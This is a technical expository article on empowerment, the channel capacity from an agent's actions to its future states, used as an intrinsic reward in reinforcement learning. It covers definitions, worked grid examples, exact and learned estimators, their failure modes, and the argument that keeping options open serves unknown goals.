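# Empowerment and information-theoretic intrinsic rewards as proxies for general competence

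## What empowerment measures

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. In each state of its environment, the agent picks an action using a rule called its policy, and the action leads to a new state. After every step the agent receives a reward, a number that rates what happened, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

Someone has to write the function that computes the reward. In a video game, the score is enough, but elsewhere the function is harder to write than it looks. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) notes that hand-built rewards often contain unexpected errors, and that building a helpful one can take as much work as the task itself. To reward a robot for each step that brings it nearer to its destination, a designer must already know the shortest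 path, which is what the robot was supposed to find. The problem is even harder when the designer does not yet know which tasks will come up.

A program computes an intrinsic reward from the agent's own interaction with its environment, without reference to a task. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, add that such a reward does not depend on what the observations mean, so the same formula applies to a thermostat reading and a camera image. The reward cannot be checked against a task, and hardly anyone wants the quantity for its own sake, so the only way to judge it is by the behaviour it produces.

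Empowerment is an intrinsic reward of this kind. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's choices can carry into its future states or, very roughly, a count of the different futures the agent could reliably bring about from its current state. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced it in two 2005 papers, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* and *Empowerment*. They wanted a single utility function that would suit any animal or robot without redesign, and summarized their candidate as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

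Other intrinsic rewards include a novelty bonus, which rises when the agent reaches a state it has seldom visited, and a prediction-error bonus, which rises when its model predicts an observation poorly. Empowerment depends on neither novelty nor prediction error. A state therefore has the same empowerment on the thousandth visit as on the first, and a screen of random static adds none because the agent's actions don't change what the screen shows.

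### Information and capacity

The definition comes from information theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon developed for communication lines, and it needs three quantities.

Entropy is the uncertainty about a random variable X before anyone has looked at it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among N equally likely values has log₂ N bits, and an outcome known in advance has 0 bits. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

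Mutual information is the difference between the two, that is, how many bits knowing one variable tells about the other, on average:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

It is symmetric. Y tells exactly as much about X as X tells about Y.

Now let X be what a sender puts into a channel and Y what comes out at the far end, with the channel itself fixing the probabilities p(y|x). How much gets through depends partly on the sender. Someone who transmits the same symbol all day conveys nothing, even over a perfect line. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case, the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input:

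C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

Mutual information therefore belongs to a channel together with somebody's habits of using it, and capacity belongs to the channel alone.

Klyubin and colleagues treated the world as such a channel. The agent's actions are the input, and the output is what its sensors read some steps later. Write A for a sequence of n actions, s for the present state and S′ for the state n steps on. The n-step empowerment of s is then

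E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where p(a) ranges over every probability distribution on action sequences. The number of steps n is the horizon.

Besides finding the best case, the maximization helps separate influence from correlation. Mutual information in recorded behaviour can come from correlation alone. If a man opens his umbrella whenever it is about to rain, his umbrella use and the wet streets share a good deal of information, though he has no control over the weather. Klyubin and colleagues avoid this problem by supposing an agent with "free will", whose action sequence does not depend on the state of anything else. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) make the same point in terms of causal inference in *Empowerment*, their survey of the field's first years. The relevant probabilities are those that result from intervening on the actions, not those estimated by observing them.

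### What the two halves reward

Since mutual information is symmetric, the quantity inside the maximum splits in two ways (everything here is conditional on the present state s, which the notation drops):

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A) = H(A) − H(A|S′)

When the mutual information is written as H(S′) − H(S′|A), the first term is large when many different end states occur, and the second is large when the agent cannot predict where its chosen actions will lead. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, calls the two ingredients variety and controllability. A gambler at a roulette table sees plenty of variety in where the ball lands, but the bets don't affect it, so the two terms are equal and the difference is zero.

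The mutual information between actions and end states can also be written as H(A) − H(A|S′). H(A) is large when the agent draws on many different action sequences, and H(A|S′) is large when the end state doesn't reveal which sequence led to it. A large repertoire therefore adds information only to the extent that its sequences lead to distinguishable end states. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) gives an example with three options, one of which always leads to one state while the other two always lead to another. The agent effectively has two options, and it gets a full bit by using the option without a duplicate half of the time and splitting the other half between the duplicates in any proportion. Choosing all three equally often gives only 0.92 bits. This form of the equation also suggests estimating empowerment in large worlds by training a model to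 guess the option from the end state.

### A grid and a faulty switch

For example, an agent on a square grid can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay, and it senses which cell it occupies. Every action has one certain outcome, so H(S′|A) is zero and empowerment is the maximum entropy of the final cell. Entropy is highest when all reachable cells are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach. Klyubin and colleagues calculated that this number is 2n² + 2n + 1 after n steps on an unbounded grid. Two steps give 13 cells, or 3.70 bits.

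There are 25 two-step sequences, however, and only 13 places to end up. Staying twice and the four ways of stepping out and back all end at the start, so an agent that picked among the 25 at random would end there a fifth of the time, and the mutual information would be 3.54 bits. To get the full 3.70, the agent must make less use of sequences that share an end cell with others. The actions-first form gives the same 3.54 bits for random choice, because 25 equally likely sequences have an entropy of 4.64 bits, and seeing the end cell leaves an average of 1.10 bits of uncertainty about which sequence the agent ran.

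When the agent is in the corner of a large room, where a move into a wall leaves it in place, it still has 25 action sequences, but they lead to only 6 cells. Its empowerment changes to 2.58 bits because its surroundings are different, even though the agent itself is the same.

Noise is the reason to subtract the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. Suppose a lamp normally follows a two-position switch but does the opposite with some fixed probability. An agent that uses the two positions equally often sees the lamp on half the time, whatever that probability is.

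| Chance of a swap | H(S′), bits | H(S′\|A), bits | Empowerment, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The variety of outcomes is the same in every row, but one swap in ten removes nearly half of the capacity, and one in two leaves the agent with no influence over the lamp. The capacity of 0.53 is the amount of information someone could send through the switch per use, with suitable coding, over a long run of uses. It is not a success rate, since an agent that wants the lamp on succeeds nine times in ten.

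### Choosing the sensor and the horizon

Both examples took for granted what counts as a different outcome. Klyubin and colleagues distinguish outcomes by what the agent's own sensors register, so influence it can never perceive does not count. In one of their examples, turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right if the agent feels its hands, but not if it registers only the page number. In another, a neurosurgeon might see that a person can make a particular neuron fire, but the person does not have that option unless the firing has some effect they can perceive.

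Empowerment depends on what the agent's sensor reports. On the grid with no box and a horizon of five steps, the agent can reach 61 cells from any starting point, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent can push. If the sensor reports the box's position, empowerment rises as the agent gets closer to the box, to a maximum of 7.79 bits, because many action sequences that finish in the same cell now leave the box in different places. If the sensor omits the box, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere. The world and the actions are the same in both cases, so the designer's choice of sensor determines whether the box matters. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit by writing the sensor as a matrix that selects the parts of the future state the agent is to control.

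The horizon is also a choice. With a one-step horizon, a dead end in a maze scores 1 bit (leave or stay), an open cell scores 2.32 bits, and nothing beyond the neighbouring cells affects the score. If the horizon is too long, positions can all score the same. In an empty room of ten cells by ten, an agent with 18 steps can reach every cell from every other, so the corner and the centre, like all other positions, score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Empowerment can fairly be called task-independent, but it still depends on someone's choice of what to measure and how far ahead to look.

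### A state, a policy that seeks it, and a set of skills

Empowerment, as defined above, is a property of a state. It measures what the agent could do from that state, whether or not the agent ever does it. The phrase "empowered agent" makes it easy to confuse this number with a way of behaving.

A policy that seeks empowerment uses those numbers as its reward and moves towards states where they are high. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes a simple version in which the agent computes the empowerment of each state it could enter next and moves to the one with the highest. In the large room with the two-step horizon, such an agent starting in a corner has an empowerment of 2.58 bits. A step along the wall raises this to 3.00, a step away from the wall to 3.46, and two more steps to 3.58 and then 3.70. The agent is then two cells clear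 of both walls and can stay there indefinitely, because no move would increase its empowerment.

The distribution over action sequences that attains the capacity is very different from this, since it would send the agent from that same cell to each of 13 destinations with equal probability. Salge and colleagues state that an empowerment-driven agent does not act on this distribution, because it only works out how it could affect the world. The preprint *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) likewise treats the maximizing policy as a way to score the state, not as a prediction of what anyone will do.

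An agent that is still learning cannot yet do everything that is possible, so it helps to distinguish potential from effective empowerment. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), also a preprint, traces this distinction to earlier work by Philippe Capdepuy. Suppose the agent has a set of policies, called skills, and a code z that selects among them. Effective empowerment, I(Z; S₊ | s), is the information that a randomly drawn z gives about a later state S₊ when the agent runs the selected skill from state s. Potential empowerment is the largest value of this quantity that any set of policies could achieve from s.

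On the open grid, four skills that each walk two cells in a different compass direction have an effective empowerment of 2 bits, while the cell's potential empowerment is 3.70 bits. If training goes badly and all four skills walk north, effective empowerment falls to zero but potential empowerment stays the same. Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment, so a set of learned skills gives a lower bound on what the state allows. A low bound may be due to poor skills or to a state that allows little control.

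Gregor and colleagues had already pointed out that a possible outcome is no use to an agent that cannot learn to bring it about. They concluded that an agent should head for the states where it expects to have the most control after learning, which may not be the states where it has the most control now.

### Committing in advance, or looking first

The original definition is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes the whole action sequence in advance and carries it out without responding to what it observes. A closed-loop agent lets each action depend on what it has observed so far. For a long time researchers computed the open-loop form almost exclusively, because it lets them treat a whole sequence as a single action. Salge and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to require much more computation.

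With noise, however, open-loop empowerment can be zero when closed-loop empowerment is not. For example, suppose an agent is outside a room with two doors. One door is locked at random, and a light shows which is open. The agent tries a door and the light goes out, so the final state records only whether the agent is inside or outside. If the agent must choose "left" or "right" before seeing the light, it gets in half the time either way. Its choice gives no information about where it ends up, so its open-loop empowerment is zero. If it can look at the light first, it can choose between "take the open door" and "take the locked one", and its closed-loop empowerment is one bit.

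Gregor and colleagues built a larger example, a "dangerous" grid world consisting of a chessboard-patterned square with a corridor attached. On cells of one colour only left and right are safe, and on the other colour only up and down. Any other action sends the agent to a trap at the end of the corridor, from which it rarely escapes. Because safe moves sometimes fail, an agent that commits to a sequence of actions soon loses track of which colour it is on and falls into the trap, whereas one that keeps observing its position can move around the square indefinitely. Calculated exactly for horizons of one to six steps, open-loop empowerment was low in the square and fell further as the sequences got longer. It was highest in the corridor, so an agent that maximized it would go there and stay beside the trap.

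That world was designed to produce this result, but ordinary noise produces a milder version of it. Gregor and colleagues trained open-loop and closed-loop agents with options 25 steps long in a four-room grid of 25 by 25 cells, where the environment pushes the agent at random after each step. The open-loop agent could reliably reach an effective total of about 4.7 states, and the closed-loop agent about 45.9. A network learned the policies behind these figures, so training may account for some of the gap. Still, a nearly tenfold difference is hard to reconcile with the expectation that feedback would matter little.

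For the same state and the same definition of an outcome, closed-loop empowerment is never smaller than open-loop empowerment, since an agent can ignore what it observes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the closed-loop form a general definition using directed information, a relative of mutual information for channels with feedback. Directed information sums, over the steps of the horizon, the information that the actions so far provide about the next state beyond what the earlier states already provided. Their definition also treats the whole path as the outcome, whereas the 2005 definition used only the end state. That difference alone changes the result on the open grid, where nothing is random and observing doesn't help the agent. All 25 two-step sequences trace different paths, so the cell that scored 3.70 bits by its end states scores 4.64 bits by its paths.

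## How empowerment is calculated and estimated

The open grid was an easy case because nothing on it is random, so a program only has to count the reachable cells, working outward one step at a time. Counting is not enough when there is noise, because each action sequence can lead to several end states, and these overlap between sequences. The program then has to find the probability distribution over action sequences that maximizes the mutual information between the sequence and the end state.

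With five actions, that distribution covers 25 sequences of two steps, nearly 10 million of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. The answer also holds for only one state, so an agent that compares the five cells it could enter next has to solve five such problems before every move.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

For small problems, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm (1972) finds the capacity to any desired precision. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives its steps for empowerment. The algorithm needs the probability p(s′|s,a) of each end state s′ after each action sequence a from state s, and it runs as follows.

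1. Give every action sequence a the same probability p(a).
2. Work out how often each end state occurs overall: p(s′) = Σ p(a) p(s′|s,a).
3. For each sequence, compute d(a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) log₂ [p(s′|s,a) / p(s′)], which measures how far the outcomes of that sequence differ from the overall mix.
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

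The average of d(a) over the current distribution is the mutual information. Each round moves probability towards the sequences with the most distinctive outcomes, which makes those outcomes more common and so less distinctive. The capacity lies between the average and largest values of d(a), so a program can stop once those two values are close enough.

For example, suppose action A always yields outcome 1, and action B yields outcome 1 or 2 with equal chance. If both actions start with probability 0.5, outcome 1 occurs three quarters of the time. Then d(A) = log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415, and d(B) = ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208, for an average of 0.311 bits. The update multiplies the probability of A by 1.333 and that of B by 1.155. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, p(B) is 0.464.

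| Updates | p(B) | d(A) | d(B) | Information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.4 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

At the optimum both actions have the same d, so moving probability from one to the other gains nothing. B is noisier, but the best distribution still gives it a probability of 40% because only B can produce outcome 2.

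The algorithm is exact, but it has to list every action sequence and state. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give its computational complexity as on the order of NⁿS² for N actions, n steps and S states. If the state is a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, S is 2⁴⁰⁰, a number with 121 digits. Salge and colleagues describe one way to reach longer horizons, called impoverished empowerment. It keeps only the few short action sequences that contribute most to empowerment, then builds further sequences from the states where those end.

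### Continuous systems as Gaussian channels

A robot arm's state is made up of continuous variables, such as angles and speeds, instead of cells. Capacity is still defined for such variables, but Salge and colleagues knew of no general formula for it. The crudest way to estimate it is to divide each variable into bins and run Blahut–Arimoto on the bins, but this can create differences that aren't in the world. Their example is an agent on a line that moves 0.2 at a time and rounds its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.5, a step left and a step right round to different numbers, so the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. At 1.0, both steps round to 1, so its empowerment is zero, even though the line is the same everywhere.

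Jung and colleagues kept the actions discrete and estimated the sums over continuous states by random sampling, which is slow. *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) replaced the sampling with formulas for Gaussian distributions and tested this method on a simulated pendulum.

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, developed the Gaussian idea furthest. They start from the path the system would follow if the agent did nothing. A small push somewhere along that path shifts the final state, and if the push is small enough the shift is proportional to it. The matrix F(s) collects these sensitivities, one entry for each combination of a final-state variable and an action. The effect of a whole sequence of small actions δA on the final state is then

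δS′ = F(s) δA + noise

With Gaussian noise, information theory supplies the capacity of this channel. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction,

E(s) = max ½ Σ log₂(1 + ρᵢ² pᵢ), with every pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ pᵢ = P

The ρᵢ are the singular values of F(s). Each is the factor by which the dynamics amplify a push along one independent direction. P is the total power of the control signal, and pᵢ is the share that goes into direction i. Tiomkin and colleagues print ρᵢ without the square, which is correct only if ρᵢ stands for the squared singular value. The equivalent formula in the preprint *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) includes the square because it contains F twice, once transposed.

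A standard procedure called water-filling finds the best way to split the power between directions. If the gains are 2 and 0.5, a total power of 1 all goes to the stronger direction, and the capacity is 1.16 bits. With a total power of 10, the weaker direction gets 3.125 and the capacity is 2.83 bits. This method doesn't need to search over action sequences, and doubling the horizon only makes the matrix wider.

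The method assumes small actions, small noise and Gaussian distributions, and the program must know the dynamics or estimate their derivatives. The system itself can be nonlinear, since F changes from state to state. Tiomkin and colleagues argue that weak control is the interesting case, because an agent with unlimited force could push the system wherever it liked.

Tiomkin and colleagues' main theoretical result connects empowerment to Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly nearby paths of a system separate. If the agent acts once and the final state comes much later, the singular values of F grow or shrink at rates they call control Lyapunov exponents. These are ordinary Lyapunov exponents restricted to the directions the agent can push, so high empowerment means the system is highly sensitive to the agent's own actions.

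In the linear approximation, for example, a small kick moves a frictionless pendulum on a 1-metre rod more than twice as far in half a second when it starts upright as when it starts hanging down, because gravity amplifies the motion at the top and opposes it at the bottom. Tiomkin and colleagues simulated such a pendulum with a 1-kilogram weight and a motor with about a tenth of the strength needed to hold the weight out horizontally. A controller that always moved towards higher empowerment, calculated over half a second, swung the pendulum back and forth for about 13 seconds, brought it to the top and balanced it there. The calculated empowerment converged as they shortened the time step, so it was not an artefact of the step size.

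Chung and colleagues object that the calculation measures control around the path of an agent that does nothing, which may be a poor guide to control around the path of an agent that acts forcefully. They instead calculate F around the action sequence the controller is considering, and the controller searches for the sequence with the highest value. On a simulated one-legged hopper, they found that empowerment from the older method fluctuated wildly and the controller failed to stabilize the robot, whereas with their version it got the robot up from a fall and kept it stable.

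### Guessing the action from the outcome

The other main approach needs no formula for the dynamics. It starts from the actions-first form of mutual information:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

The first term is easy, because the program itself chooses the actions from a known distribution π(a|s). The second depends on p(a|s,s′), the probability that the agent took action a, given that it went from s to s′. Nobody knows that probability in a new environment. But a program can train a model q(a|s,s′) to guess the action from examples, and the error this introduces always has the same sign:

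E[log p(a|s,s′)] − E[log q(a|s,s′)] = E[KL(p ‖ q)] ≥ 0

E without a state after it stands for an average over the agent's experience. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is never negative. The left-hand average, E[log p(a|s,s′)], equals −H(A|S′,s), so putting q in its place can only lower the total. Since H(A|s) is −E[log π(a|s)], the result is

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ E[log q(a|s,s′) − log π(a|s)]

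This is the variational lower bound that Mohamed and Rezende take from Barber and Agakov. The quantity inside the average is available after every step, so it can serve directly as a reward:

r = log q(a|s,s′) − log π(a|s)

The first term is high when the agent's action can be inferred from the outcome, and the second raises the reward for actions the policy rarely chooses. If A and B are equally likely in the earlier example, outcome 1 comes from A two thirds of the time. A model that gives the correct probabilities produces a reward of 0.415 for A, −0.585 for B followed by outcome 1, and 1 for B followed by outcome 2. The average is 0.311 bits, the same as before.

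If the model instead gives even odds after outcome 1, the average falls to 0.25. If it gives A a 99% probability after outcome 1, the average is −0.67, although true mutual information can't be negative. The world and the policy are the same in all three cases.

Belikov (2026), in the tutorial preprint *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, explains why researchers usually predict the action from the outcome rather than the outcome from the action. Few actions could have taken the agent from one given state to another, but a state can have many possible successors, and a simple model tends to predict a point between them that matches none of them.

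### Empowerment from pixels

Mohamed and Rezende, at Google DeepMind, built the first version of this method with deep networks in 2015. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, turns the pixels into a short list of numbers. A second network, the decoder q, takes the start and end states and predicts the action sequence between them, one action at a time. A third network learns the source, the distribution from which the agent draws its imagined action sequences.

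Training alternates between the decoder and the source. First the decoder learns from recorded experience by supervised learning. Then the source shifts towards the sequences that the decoder can recover, with probabilities proportional to exp(E[log q(a|s,s′)]), adjusted by a temperature that limits how spread out the source can become. With a perfect decoder and a temperature of 1, this step is exactly the Blahut–Arimoto update. In the example, the weights are 0.667 for A and 0.577 for B, which again gives p(B) = 0.464. The method therefore approximates Blahut–Arimoto from samples, and its computation grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially.

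Dividing the source's probabilities by a normalizing constant makes them add up to 1. The logarithm of that constant, scaled by the temperature, estimates empowerment, so Mohamed and Rezende trained one more output to predict the logarithm. After training, a single pass through the network estimates a state's empowerment. The agent then picks the action whose next state has the highest expected empowerment.

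They checked the estimates against exact values from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm in rooms with at most 400 states, using five actions and a five-step horizon. The estimated and exact values peaked in the same places. In a two-room environment, their correlation was 1.00 and the R² was 0.90, which is close to perfect for an agent that only compares states. They also tested scenes with keys, movable boxes and flowing lava, where the exact calculation is infeasible. The box results matched an earlier experiment by Salge and colleagues, with high empowerment near boxes that the agent could move. For the keys and the lava, they judged the method by whether the results looked sensible.

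Later methods use the same mathematics but replace the action sequence with a code that selects a skill, and the decoder with a classifier that predicts the code.

### Learned channels and mismatched pairs

*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) returns to the Gaussian channel but learns it from data. Its method, Latent-GCE, uses two networks to compress observations and action sequences into latent vectors. A third network produces a matrix for each state, and training adjusts all three networks so that the matrix times the latent actions predicts the latent end state. The method then estimates empowerment by applying water-filling to the matrix's singular values. This extends the linear method to images and to systems whose equations are unknown.

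Zhao and colleagues compared Latent-GCE with variational methods, including Mohamed and Rezende's. For a ball in a box, every method correctly placed the highest empowerment in the centre. For a pendulum, only Latent-GCE consistently trained a policy that balanced it at the top, and its estimates varied less over ten training runs. However, the "true" pendulum values came from the linear-Gaussian formula with known dynamics, so the test suited Latent-GCE, which fits a linear-Gaussian channel.

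They also describe their estimator as unbiased, but it can be unbiased only for the capacity of the channel the networks have learned. If that channel models the world poorly, the estimate can be too high or too low, whereas a variational bound errs in a known direction on average.

Contrastive estimators need neither a channel nor a decoder. They train a network to give high scores to pairs that really occurred together, such as an action and its outcome, and low scores to mismatched pairs. InfoNCE, a common version, gives the network K candidates, one of which is the true partner. The estimate is log K plus the average log-probability that the network assigns to the true partner. MINE instead takes the average score of true pairs and subtracts the logarithm of the average exponentiated score of mismatched pairs. This type of bound goes back to Donsker and Varadhan. *Contrastive Predictive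 Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) shows that theirs is the tightest member of a family of bounds whose loosest member is known as NWJ.

### How the estimates mislead

An empowerment estimate can be low for reasons other than a lack of control. Belikov explains that the expected reward can't exceed the mutual information under the current policy, which can't exceed empowerment. A poor decoder causes the first gap, and a poor choice of actions causes the second. The gaps do harm mainly when they differ between states. A decoder is usually worst in states the agent has seldom visited, so those states look less empowered than they are, and an agent that follows the estimate has a reason to avoid them.

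An InfoNCE estimate can't exceed log K, where K is the number of candidates, because the probability of picking the right candidate can't exceed 1 and so its logarithm can't exceed 0. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this limit in a setting with learned skills. In the open grid with a ten-step horizon, a cell far from any wall has 221 reachable cells and 7.79 bits of empowerment, while a corner has 66 reachable cells and 6.04 bits. With 64 candidates, the estimate stops at 6 bits in both places and the difference disappears. To measure 20 bits, InfoNCE would need about a million candidates.

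A set of K skills also carries at most log₂ K bits however well the estimator works, so sixteen skills can't convey more than 4 bits. This limit applies to effective empowerment, not potential empowerment.

Estimators without the ceiling tend to have high variance. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) tested several on 20-dimensional Gaussian data whose true mutual information was known. Even with the best possible scoring function, NWJ was right on average but fluctuated widely when the information was large and the batch small. InfoNCE's estimates were steady but far too low. The paper proposed a family of estimators between these two, which can have a smaller total error than either. Choosing an estimator for a reward is difficult because a learning algorithm copes badly with a very noisy signal and learns nothing from a flat one.

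The estimate also depends on how the mismatched pairs are chosen. Programmers often create them by shuffling a batch, which pairs an action with an outcome from a different starting state. Belikov points out that this measures I(S,A; S′), which equals I(S; S′) + I(A; S′|S), and only the second term concerns control. An agent locked in one of 100 equally likely rooms would appear to have 6.64 bits of empowerment because its current room predicts its later one, even though its actual empowerment is zero. The mismatched outcomes have to come from the same starting state, and they are hard to collect outside a simulator that can return to that state.

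Belikov's playing-card example shows a related error. A dealer turns up random cards and leaves them on the table, and a robot waves left for red and right for black. The robot has no effect on the cards, but a lower bound that treats its waves as a free choice gives one bit per card, because an observer can infer every wave from the cards and each sequence of waves was improbable in advance. If the reward uses the probability of each wave given the card the robot has just seen, copying the cards gives no reward, but the result is no longer a mutual information and can be negative. The card example repeats the umbrella problem, which the original definition avoids by fixing the actions in advance.

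### What added noise repairs

In a continuous world without noise, empowerment itself can be infinite. If the final position is exactly the number the agent chose, one action can carry unlimited information, since a real number has endless digits. With noise, the information is finite but grows as the noise shrinks. If the agent picks its number from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, the channel carries 3.3 bits when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, 10 bits at 0.001, and 20 bits at one millionth.

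When the actions are discrete, empowerment saturates instead. Salge and colleagues note that in a noise-free simulator, nearly every action sequence ends at a slightly different floating-point number, so empowerment in every state equals the logarithm of the number of sequences. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the same kind of ceiling for the closed-loop form, which is the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of actions, or 23.2 bits for ten steps and five actions. If every state is at the ceiling, an agent that seeks empowerment has no reason to prefer one state to another.

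The usual way to make infinite empowerment values finite is to add noise to the outcome, so that differences much smaller than the noise no longer count. Tiomkin and colleagues interpret this noise as the resolution at which the agent perceives the final state. That is reasonable if the resolution is known, but in a simulator the programmer usually has to choose it arbitrarily.

The choice of noise level can reverse the ranking of two states. Suppose one state gives the agent a single direction of control with a gain of 10, a second state gives it two directions with a gain of 1 each, and the total power is 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the first state has an empowerment of 3.83 bits and the second 1.00. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the first has 10.47 bits and the second 13.29. Lowering the noise therefore favours states with weak control in several directions over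 states with strong control in one. The choice of units matters too, because switching from metres to millimetres while leaving the noise at 1 is equivalent to making the noise a thousand times smaller.

Even with noise, a policy with unbounded continuous actions can raise its mutual information simply by making the actions larger, as Belikov notes. The designer therefore has to cap the actions' range or, as Tiomkin and colleagues do, their power. The designer also has to choose the horizon. Chung and colleagues found their controller highly sensitive to this choice, and a longer horizon did not reliably improve behaviour.

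## The view that control over the future can stand in for unknown goals

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as an answer to a problem in biology. A single wrong action can kill an animal, and natural selection gives a species feedback largely through such deaths. Populations are finite and often small, so they can try only a fraction of the possible behaviours. Klyubin and colleagues thought this feedback was hardly enough, and suggested that animals are also guided by some moment-to-moment measure of whether their situation is improving.

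Empowerment had to be universal, with the same formula for every species, and local, depending only on the near future of the present state. Homeostasis, the regulation of variables such as body temperature and blood sugar, gives local guidance but isn't universal, because each species regulates different variables. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) looked for what such specific measures of success have in common and concluded that they all reflect how many options an organism has. More sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, higher rank gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and more money lets a person do more things. Othello players similarly seek positions with many legal moves, although only the number of discs at the end decides the game.

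Klyubin and colleagues think it unlikely that any organism computes a channel capacity. They think evolution may have produced drives, such as hunger and pain avoidance, that favor roughly the same behavior as empowerment does. They also meant empowerment to apply only when no stronger drive does, which is why they use the qualifier "all else being equal".

### From options to competence

The argument that an agent with this one rule will behave sensibly has four steps.

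1. Death and traps have zero capacity. Once an agent is dead, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that compares the states it could enter next will avoid the fatal ones.
2. Tools and resources add outcomes. With a stick, an agent can move objects beyond its reach, so it has more distinguishable futures than it would without one.
3. Noise adds nothing. Variety that the agent doesn't control cancels out of the formula, so the agent prefers places where its actions have predictable effects.
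4. Options kept now serve goals that arrive later. A goalkeeper who has no idea where a penalty will go stands in the middle of the goal.

Steps 1 to 3 follow from the definition, although the first is weaker than it sounds. Falling into a pit is a distinguishable outcome, so standing next to one reduces empowerment only slightly. On the open grid, a pit immediately east of the agent leaves its one-step empowerment at 2.32 bits and lowers its two-step empowerment from 3.70 to 3.58 bits, because the agent can no longer reach the cell beyond the pit. The agent stays out because it compares the empowerment of its possible next states, and the pit's is zero.

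Step 4 is a claim about goals, which don't appear in the formula, so it doesn't follow from the definition and needs its own argument.

### A goal drawn at random

The simplest case has a short proof. Suppose the world has N cells, actions are deterministic, the agent can always stay where it is, and its sensor reports its cell. The agent chooses where to wait. Someone then picks one of the N cells uniformly at random, and the agent has n steps to get there.

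Let R be the number of cells it can reach in n steps. In this world E = log₂ R, so R = 2^E, and

P(goal within reach) = R/N = 2^E/N

In a room of ten cells by ten, an agent with a two-step horizon has a 13% chance of being able to reach a randomly placed goal if it starts in the open, and a 6% chance if it starts in a corner. Each extra bit of empowerment doubles this chance, so the cell with the highest empowerment is always the best place to wait for a goal to appear. Klyubin and colleagues make the same claim without the formula, saying that a highly empowered state is a good guess for a starting point when a goal may emerge suddenly.

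The assumption that all goals are equally likely matters a lot. If half of all goals are instead to reach a charger in the corner, and the other half are spread evenly over the 100 cells, an agent that waits in the corner succeeds 53% of the time, and one that waits in the middle succeeds 6.5% of the time.

Klyubin and colleagues raise a counterexample themselves. Someone with a pole balanced on a cart might want it to fall to the right, which takes no skill. They answer that an agent with an upright pole can let it fall whenever it likes, but an agent with a fallen pole can't raise it. This is a good answer, but it relies on more than counting reachable states. Given time, an agent can reach every state from the upright pole that it can reach from the fallen one, so upright is at least as good for any goal, however likely that goal is. This isn't true of the corner and the middle of the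 room. Each gives access within two steps to cells that the other does not, so only the assumption that goals are equally likely justifies comparing the totals.

With noise, the chance of success is the average, over goals s′, of the agent's best chance of reaching each one, (1/N) Σ max p(s′|a), where the maximum is over action sequences a. By Jensen's inequality, this average is at least 2^E/N, so empowerment still gives a guaranteed minimum. However, of two situations, the one with higher empowerment can have the lower chance of success.

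For example, suppose an agent can set a lamp to red or green. A switch that gives the wrong colour one time in ten has a capacity of 0.53 bits. A switch that gives the right colour six times in ten and otherwise leaves the lamp dark has a capacity of 0.60 bits. If the agent has to produce a colour picked at random, it succeeds 90% of the time with the first switch but only 60% with the second, even though the second has the higher capacity. A dark lamp shows that the choice was lost, which helps someone receiving a message but not someone who wanted a red lamp. Capacity is a long-run measure, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, but an agent gets only one attempt at a goal that arises once.

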